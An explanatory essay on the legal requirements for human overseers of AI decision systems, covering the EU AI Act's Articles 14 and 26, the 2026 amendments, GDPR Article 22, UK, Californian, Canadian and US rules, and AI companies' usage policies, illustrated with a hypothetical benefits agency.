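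The word "separately" matters in that rule. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. The requirement for two people has an exception, though. It does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. (Article 26 separately forbids police to take a decision that harms someone legally based solely on a match from recorded footage.)

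The opposing reading is based on the other paragraphs of Article 14, which require that people can oversee the system "effectively" and state that oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness is therefore the standard for legal assessment, and that the overseer's task clearly extends beyond errors of accuracy to the protection of fundamental rights. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists for general readers, assumes that overseers will be responsible for detecting errors and discriminatory outcomes.

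Effectiveness is hard to separate from judgment. If the technician can override recommendations but cannot tell which are wrong, and so overrides 50 of the day's 1,000 at random, the technician will on average correct 2.5 wrong recommendations and replace 47.5 right ones with wrong decisions. The agency would go from 50 wrong decisions a day to about 95. Leaving every recommendation alone would keep the total at 50, but then the override power would have no effect. For this kind of error, the power to override reduces risk only when the person who holds it can judge the case.

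Oversight is also meant to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If a provider sells a system to advise officers, and busy officers predictably let it decide for them, that arguably fits the definition. A provider who took this seriously would have to design the system for officers who are about to confirm a refusal without reading it.

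The counter-reading is the more convincing one for systems whose main danger is a wrong decision about a person. It is weaker for a system that controls the water pressure in a city's pipes, where the danger is a malfunction and a good technician may be the right overseer. Article 14(3) allows for this difference by requiring oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. But the counter-reading doesn't settle how good the overseer's judgment must be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play in automated decisions, points out that a threshold for effectiveness is hard to set without an agreed measure of "safe enough". No court has ruled on the question, and none is likely to before the duties apply.

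### The provider designs and the deployer staffs

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and appoint the overseers, but can decide how to organise its own staff and resources.

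For the benefits system, the provider might build a screen that shows the bank statement next to the recommendation, with a button to override the recommendation. The provider might also instruct agencies to have someone who knows benefits law review every refusal. The agency would choose the officers, train them and decide how many files each one gets.

If the agency develops the system itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is both the provider and the deployer. The Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities.

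Dividing the work this way becomes harder with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An overseer who can only react may step in only after an agent has sent the letters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes oversight that acts in advance. It argues that if reacting alone isn't effective enough, the word "effectively" in Article 14 obliges providers to design agents so that people can oversee them in advance. Deployers would still have to find people to do that oversight.

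### Competence, training, authority and support

The Act's rule on appointing overseers is a single sentence in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act defines none of these four terms. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's commentary from In Principle, observes that the Act clearly calls for human oversight but is much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

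A deployer might read the sentence in either of these ways:

- *Competence in the system.* The overseer knows how the software works, has completed the provider's course, may press the stop button and can telephone the provider's helpdesk. The technician qualifies.
- *Competence in the decision.* The overseer could decide the application without the system, knows how the system tends to go wrong, may change the result, and has enough time and the whole file. Only a benefits officer with some extra training qualifies.

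The word "necessary" in Article 26(2) helps to determine whether overseers need the competence only to monitor a system's operation or also to judge its decisions, because competence has to be necessary for some purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer should identify that purpose by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. If effective oversight means reducing the risk of wrong refusals, the necessary competence includes being able to recognise a wrong refusal.

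The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but create no duties themselves, give limited help on what competence overseers need. Recital 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, repeats that overseers should have the necessary competence. Recital 91 adds that this includes, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how they fail. It would help an officer understand why a system might mistake one deposit for a monthly wage, but it wouldn't teach the officer the rule about back pay. So the one kind of competence Recital 91 names is closer to the technician's knowledge than to the officer's. The words "in particular" leave room for other kinds, though, and a doctor who oversees a diagnostic system presumably needs medical knowledge as well as AI literacy.

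Expertise in the decision isn't enough either. *Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that might appoint judges to oversee the decision-support systems they use, with the judges reviewing each output and choosing whether to follow it. Although few people are better qualified to judge a legal question, the article concludes that the task is too big for these judges alone and proposes involving them in a different way. A judge who sees one case at a time, like the officer who reads 40 files a day, can't notice that the system is slowly getting worse.

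Article 14(4) and Article 26(2) both refer to "natural persons" in the plural, and neither requires each overseer to have every listed ability. The agency could reasonably assign monitoring to the technician and judgment to officers, provided that together they have them all.

### Monitoring and reporting under Article 26(5)

Deployers must also monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by following their sector's internal governance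 rules.

Much of this is operational monitoring. But the Act's definition of a "serious incident", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, as well as events such as deaths and power cuts. Suppose the benefits system treats disability payments as wages and refuses hundreds of disabled applicants. The agency can recognise this as an incident it must report only if somebody who knows the rules reads the files.

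The reporting duty begins when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk or has identified an incident. An agency whose overseers can't recognise wrong decisions will rarely reach that point, so its record will look cleaner than that of an agency with attentive officers. An inspector should therefore treat an absence of reports as a reason to check how well the overseers detect wrong decisions.

Two smaller duties help anyone who later has to reconstruct what happened. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, which would cover the wage records that stopped updating in February. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If appeals at the agency often take longer than that, keeping the logs longer would be sensible.

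### The law after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
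| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use before the relevant date | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |
| Other systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |

The last row is a large exception. A lender whose credit-scoring system was on the market in November 2027 could use it for years without any duty under Article 26(2), as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model sold after the deadline.

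*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that, in the meantime, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A deployer therefore has good reason to write its requirements into the purchase agreement now. The agency could ask for the full file beside each recommendation, and for a log of both the recommendation and the officer's final decision.

The amendments leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but rewrite Article 4, which covers AI literacy. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer, not only those with high-risk systems. It previously required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of it, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU's stated reason is that the stricter duty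 didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly on smaller companies.

The Act's wording doesn't support treating an overseer's competence as a matter of best efforts, even though Recital 91 explains competence partly through AI literacy, which deployers no longer have to guarantee. The new sentence in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", meaning the obligation in Article 4. Article 26(2) is a separate duty about the particular people whom the deployer assigns to oversight, and they must *have* the necessary competence. An agency could meet Article 4 by offering all its staff a good course, even if some of them learned little. If one of those who learned little then became an overseer, the agency would be in breach of Article 26(2) once it applies.

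Two other changes could affect overseers later. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems must now cover Article 26 as well as the design requirements, so they could explain what "necessary competence" means. For regulated products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

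### The draft European standard

Much of the detail should come from harmonised standards, technical documents that providers can follow to be presumed to comply with the Act. The one on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft of it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took public comments until 7 October.

The draft's published table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure:

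- *Retrospective review*, which would presumably cover officers who re-decide a sample of last month's files.
- *Alert-triggered intervention*, in which a warning prompts somebody to act.
- *Continuous monitoring*, in which somebody watches the system as it runs.

These categories describe when a person checks the system, and a person could do the checks in any of the three without being able to judge the system's decisions.

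Other headings cover overloaded overseers, cases in which a human can't technically intervene in real time, and training material. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own clause. Separate clauses cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which suggests that the drafters considered awareness alone insufficient.

Only one heading mentions reviewers' competency, and it is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act itself requires two competent people to confirm a match. The headings don't show whether the clauses on training or on deployers' measures also cover competence. According to DIN, a working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is responsible for the draft at European level, and the text may still change after the comments. A deployer writing a job description for an overseer of a benefits or hiring system shouldn't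 wait for the final text.

### Spain's guide for officers and technicians

Spain's AI supervision agency has gone further than the Act in saying who needs to know what. AESIA (2025) published a guide to Article 14, which isn't legally binding, with a system for granting aid to families as one of its examples. The guide distinguishes the people responsible for granting aid from the technicians who run the system:

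- *Officers* need information in plain language that lets them check whether decisions follow the aid policy, how accurately the system predicts which families will face social exclusion, and whether similar families get similar results. They also need details of each prediction and decision.
- *Technicians* need the same information, and a technical view of it as well.

The guide makes a similar distinction for an insulin pump, between the doctors responsible for the doses and the software technicians.

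AESIA, a national authority, also reads a requirement into Article 14(4) that the Act doesn't state, which is that overseers must know about the decision itself. This comes in its explanation of the point on automation bias, which seems to be only about attitude. AESIA states that the people who interact with the system must have proper training in the "business process" it supports, because they evaluate the output and make the final decision. In the agency's case, that process is deciding who is entitled to benefits. The reading is sensible, but AESIA doesn't explain how it follows from the wording, and a court might not accept it.

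The guide usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It doesn't particularly recommend oversight that only reverses decisions afterwards. For the benefits agency, this would mean having 25 officers review every application.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* takes almost the opposite view of the officers' role. It defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce risks. On this definition, the normal decision process does not depend on an overseer. The 25 officers would be part of that process, which somebody else should oversee, and an officer who clicks "approve" without real judgment "does not thereby become an overseer". The paper also suggests that well-designed supervision from outside the process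 can protect people better than human involvement in each decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, appears to demand.

The agency could combine the two positions. Officers would decide each application, as AESIA recommends, and a senior officer who doesn't work the queue would re-read some of their decisions and be able to stop the process. The agency shouldn't count 25 signatures as oversight without checking whether anyone read the files.

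### Criticisms of Article 14, and some replies

Enqvist warned in 2023 against trusting providers too much to secure the conditions for oversight. The final Act partly addresses this concern through Article 26(2), which expressly requires deployers to appoint competent people to oversee the system. The Commission's original proposal had no equivalent. But providers still identify the oversight measures, and they have little reason to tell customers that a product needs many trained staff to oversee it.

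Laux and Ruschemeier find the same imbalance in the rule on automation bias. The Act mentions this bias only among the provider's obligations, yet the deployer has more control over workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which all influence it. Starting with the provider has some merit, because the provider can fix a misleading screen once for hundreds of deployers, but a well-designed screen won't help an officer who has 300 files to finish by five o'clock. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26(2) as also obliging deployers to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes.

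They also doubt that awareness is the right target. Providers may treat the requirement as a duty to display a notice, and people who have read a notice can still confirm every output. A provider could also protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt the system constantly, which would lead them to overturn correct outputs. And a lack of awareness is difficult to prove, since a single wrong decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased. They suggest that experts examine the conditions of review, including the time stamps. If an officer confirmed 200 refusals at nine seconds each, and reading a bank statement takes minutes, an expert can conclude that the review was inadequate without knowing the officer's state of mind. Testing overseers on known errors would give even better evidence, and AESIA's guide recommends a version of this.

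A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from these rules by assessing it as not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system, and that Article 14 then doesn't protect them. A deployer should ask whether its provider has claimed this exemption.

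Overseers and providers may also disagree about what a wrong output is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result is unfair by the provider's measure. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer who looks at the applications may consider the result fair. The provider's threshold doesn't bind the overseer, who has to consider EU discrimination law. That law has relied more on context than on fixed percentages. An overseer who knows the law and the job can still spot a candidate whom the system rejected for a bad reason.

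The most basic objection is that people may not be able to do what Article 14 assumes they can. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research suggesting that overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have harmful incentives. *Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposed Act, argued that people often can't assess the quality of an algorithm's recommendations. It recommended that legislators acknowledge this in Article 14 and have oversight tested empirically, but the adopted text does neither.

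Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the work of Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. Fink organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, and warns that civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. In Fink's view, people are not great at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but are better at providing procedural safeguards, such as the hearing to which an affected person is entitled.

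This is probably too pessimistic as a general claim about accuracy at the benefits agency, where officers can decide applications without the system if they have time. But a hearing can also reveal errors. If the bank statement labels the March deposit only with a company's name, even a careful officer may mistake it for wages. The applicant knows it was back pay, and the officer can find out with one phone call.

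## What other laws ask of human reviewers

The AI Act's duties on overseers won't apply before December 2027, but other laws already govern people who review automated decisions. These laws differ in whether they require *presence* (a person takes part in the decision), *authority* (that person can change it), knowledge of the system, or a professional qualification. If the benefits agency gave its technician an override button and put the technician's name on every decision, it could claim to meet the first three requirements. Only requiring a qualification in benefits law would clearly oblige the agency to use someone who knows the rule about back pay.

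The laws also differ in what happens when there is no suitable reviewer. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, decisions with enough human involvement fall outside the rules on automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to describe whatever review they have as meaningful. California's law on health insurers, Canada's directive for federal departments and the US government's memorandum to its agencies instead require human involvement, at least for the more serious decisions.

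### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The idea goes back to 1978, when France barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect, so the benefits agency would need one of these grounds to let its system decide alone.

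In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which an officer who pressed "confirm" 1,000 times a day would take every one of those decisions outside the article. Nobody can competently change a benefits decision without knowing benefits law, so the guidelines come closer to requiring substantive judgment than the AI Act's wording does. But they don't bind courts, and they don't define competence.

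The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone into more detail. It consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and published its final guidance in July. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, under the final guidance, reviewers should also consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. This could matter a great deal at the benefits agency. If the system receives only each month's total deposits, an officer who checks the same totals will agree with the wrong refusal. To catch the error, the officer has to look at the bank statement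 or ask the applicant.

In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million under Article 22 because software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, describes the finding as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the finding stands, it will confirm that organisations need a person in the process, but the case reveals little about the quality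 of review and won't settle what the reviewer must know.

Article 22 itself may change, though the existing text applies for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that these would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not start until the European Parliament agreed on its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

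### When a score has already decided the case

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, since the agency would not count as having made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

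Under the ruling, an organisation can't assume that a decision counts as human just because a person takes the final step. The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence on its own, since careful reviewers also agree with a system that is usually right. At the benefits agency, a court could learn more from whether the officers opened the bank statements and what they did when the recommendation was wrong.

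The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set up oversight to match. It presents this as a cautious default rather than a legal interpretation.

A later ruling helps applicants find errors that reviewers miss. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the same court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo notes that they can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret and must submit that claim to an authority or court. An applicant who learns that the agency counted the March deposit as monthly income can reply that it was back pay.

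### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may now take most decisions with significant effects by automated means alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability claim. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively.

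Human intervention on request reaches only the people who ask for it. Suppose the benefits agency let its system decide alone, and each day the system wrongly refused 25 applicants and wrongly approved another 25. Those wrongly approved would have little reason to complain. If a fifth of those wrongly refused asked for a person to look again, an officer would see five of the day's 50 errors.

The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can define it through regulations that Parliament must approve. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision is based on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

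The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the official never used that opportunity.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed how to interpret the general test. In draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists five criteria for the reviewer, who should:

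- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. If an officer at the benefits agency reviewed 100 of the day's 1,000 applications, the decisions on the other 900 would still be solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the person took part, which would give an inspector more to examine than a signature.

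The training criterion covers only the system, and none of the five criteria expressly requires knowledge of the field. The last criterion is also narrower than the Dutch guidance. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this review as meaningful. But if the clock was running ten minutes fast, a manager who looks only at its records will confirm the mistake, so the manager also needs to ask the employee.

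The guidance isn't final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on online advertising, still describes the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance is needed because organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence mentioned in an ICO impact assessment from May.

### California's privacy rules

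California's privacy regulator put its test into binding rules, whose duties on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027. They cover businesses that use technology to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A business "substantially" replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, the human decision-maker must:

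1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Suppose an employer's software scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A recruiter who understands the scores, reads the applications and can invite someone with a score of 40 would probably pass. But one who simply rejects everyone below 60 would fail the second condition, even if they are senior and understand the software well.

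Failing the test isn't itself a breach, but the employer would then be using automated decision-making technology. It would have to notify applicants beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, subject to exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer, who must be able to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and overturn the decision.

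The duty to analyse other information is the strongest part of the definition, because it requires the reviewer to look beyond the score. It implies that the reviewer needs some knowledge of the field, since someone who can't tell which facts matter would struggle to analyse them. But the rules don't require a qualification or a minimum amount of time.

### Canadian and US government rules

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019 and last substantially revised in 2025, governs federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. Before using a system, a department completes an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part at defined points and a person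 must make the final decision.

The levels depend partly on how easily the department could reverse the effects of a decision. A wrong refusal that an appeal corrects within weeks might therefore fall at a level where no officer has to read the file, even if the applicant can't pay the rent in the meantime.

The directive also requires departments to train employees in the system's design and function so that they can review, explain and oversee its operation. The training requirements increase with the level, and the highest includes recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. Because this training is about the system, a department could comply with this part of the directive by training its technician to the highest standard, and rely on its ordinary staffing rules to ensure that whoever makes the final decision knows the law.

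In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't escape the rules by adding a reviewer. The UK and Californian tests create an incentive to do that.

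The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it in use, and ensure its operators have enough training to interpret and act on its output. Human oversight must be "suitable" for the use, but agencies decide what is suitable, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances. A federal benefits agency could therefore reasonably require an officer to read every refusal, but it could also argue that much less oversight is suitable.

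### Licensed clinicians under California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, sets the most specific requirement for a reviewer. It applies when health insurers use AI or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may determine medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

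A licence alone therefore isn't enough. A licensed eye doctor who knows little about heart surgery would arguably lack the competence required to refuse a heart operation. The law also specifies what the clinician must consider, so a refusal based only on the software's summary would break the law.

Even before SB 1120, only competent licensed clinicians in California could deny requests for care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120 makes clear that software can't take their place. It also adds requirements for the software itself, such as that it not base its determinations solely on data about groups of patients.

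| Rule | When it calls for a person | Authority | Knowledge of the system | Qualification in the field | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | To avoid the restriction on solely automated decisions | To change the decision | Not specified | "Competence" to change the decision, undefined | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK Act, with the ICO's draft guidance | To avoid the rules on solely automated decisions | To change the decision | Its logic, outputs, limitations and risks | None stated | In force since February 2026; guidance still a draft |
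| California's privacy rules | To avoid notices, opt-outs and other duties | To make or change the decision | How to interpret and use the output | None stated | Duties apply from January 2027 |
| Canada's directive | For final decisions at the two higher impact levels | To make the final decision | Training that increases with the level | None stated | In force; revised in 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | For all high-impact AI, to a "suitable" extent | To intervene | Enough to interpret and act on the output | None stated | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
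| California's SB 1120 | For every denial, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity | The clinician decides | None stated | A licence, and competence in the clinical issue | In force since January 2025 |

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All these rules rest on the assumption that a suitable person can notice when a system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that this assumption is mostly false. Some of the policies restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required oversight to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight any of them relied on. In the research Green reviewed, people follow bad algorithmic advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's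 reasoning don't reliably help.

A more recent experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports this for fairness. They gave some of 1,400 professionals AI recommendations on hiring and lending, either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that wasn't. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

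Legal authority to change an algorithm's result can also mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes.

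Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion and would receive written warnings about the score's limits. If judges can't correct for those limits, their discretion is a poor reason to allow the score. Ineffective oversight also shifts the blame for a wrong refusal from the provider and the agency's managers to the officer who approved it.

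Green would therefore make institutions, instead of individual reviewers, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Canada's impact assessments and the testing in M-25-21 also come before deployment, but neither requires democratic approval.

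### Why oversight can still reduce harm

People sometimes catch a system's mistakes in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to the child in each call. Because of a technical fault, staff sometimes saw a wrong score. They were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families and were used to making these decisions. The study doesn't establish that they made the right decision in each case, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that reviewers simply accept whatever score they are shown.

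The EDPS shares much of Green's criticism and warns against using oversight to justify deploying a defective system. But it holds that oversight can work under the right conditions, as one of several safeguards. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues, it says reviewers need a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system and intentions that fit the role.

Suppose the benefits agency met those conditions, and its officers corrected 30 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations but wrongly changed 10 of the 950 right ones. The agency would make 30 wrong decisions a day instead of 50, a large benefit to applicants even though 20 of the system's errors would still get through. Green's proposal doesn't rule this out, but it would require the agency to show figures like these before launch. That seems fair to ask of an organisation that wants credit for having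 reviewers.

One weakness of the proposal is that it could favour the status quo. If officers working without the system make 80 wrong decisions a day, a long approval process leaves applicants worse off while it lasts. The agency should measure its old process in the same way as the new one. A legislature that approves a system after reading a favourable summary may also be rubber-stamping, just as much as an officer who confirms a queue of refusals.

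### What a licence secures

A licence requirement answers part of Green's objection, because it addresses what the reviewer knows. A licence shows that the reviewer once met a professional standard. It also gives them a reason to review carefully, since a licensing board can discipline a doctor who signs refusals without reading the records. An inspector can check a licence in minutes, but may need to examine files for weeks to establish whether a review was "meaningful".

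But a licensed reviewer may still have too little time or never open the file, and licensed doctors have signed insurers' denials in bulk. A licensed reviewer may also not know how a particular system fails. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers relied on oncologists, who had the kind of qualification SB 1120 requires, to catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many of these doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

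Reviewers may also keep a licence after losing the skill it certifies. The World Economic Forum article that compared experts with AI on doctoral-level questions argues that overseers lose their judgment when a system does the work they used to practise on. It adds that a regulation can guarantee that overseers are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so.

Many decision-makers, including recruiters and benefits officers, generally don't need a licence, and creating one would be slow and expensive. The benefits agency could instead reserve refusals for officers who have decided applications without the system and passed a test on the current rules, including the rule on back pay.

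## What AI companies ask of the people who check their models

If the benefits agency builds its system on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it has to follow that company's usage policy as well as the law. The policy sets conditions for access to the model. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November.

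### "Qualified person" and "human review"

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) each contain two main rules about people who check a model's work:

| Rule | Who must take part | What they must do | Ability it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and public benefits | A "qualified person" | Meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, with authority to change it | Substantive judgment |
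| Anthropic, for equipment that could injure people and that a model controls without human approval | A "qualified individual" | Be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time | Operational monitoring |
| OpenAI, for tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence | A licensed professional | Have "appropriate involvement" | Probably judgment |
| OpenAI, for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | A human | "Review" | Not specified |

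Anthropic's rule on recommendations is the clearest of the four. A qualified person must have "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", and a licence if the law requires one for the work. A benefits officer would qualify without a licence, but the technician at the benefits agency wouldn't, even with an override button. An older policy required a "qualified professional in that field" to review content before a business gave it to consumers. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that its high-risk requirements didn't cover dealings between businesses. The current test is whether the recommendation concerns an individual.

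Asking people to monitor equipment makes sense, because a supervisor can see a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and press stop without knowing whether the arm picked up the right box. Anthropic also requires the equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model, to enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose.

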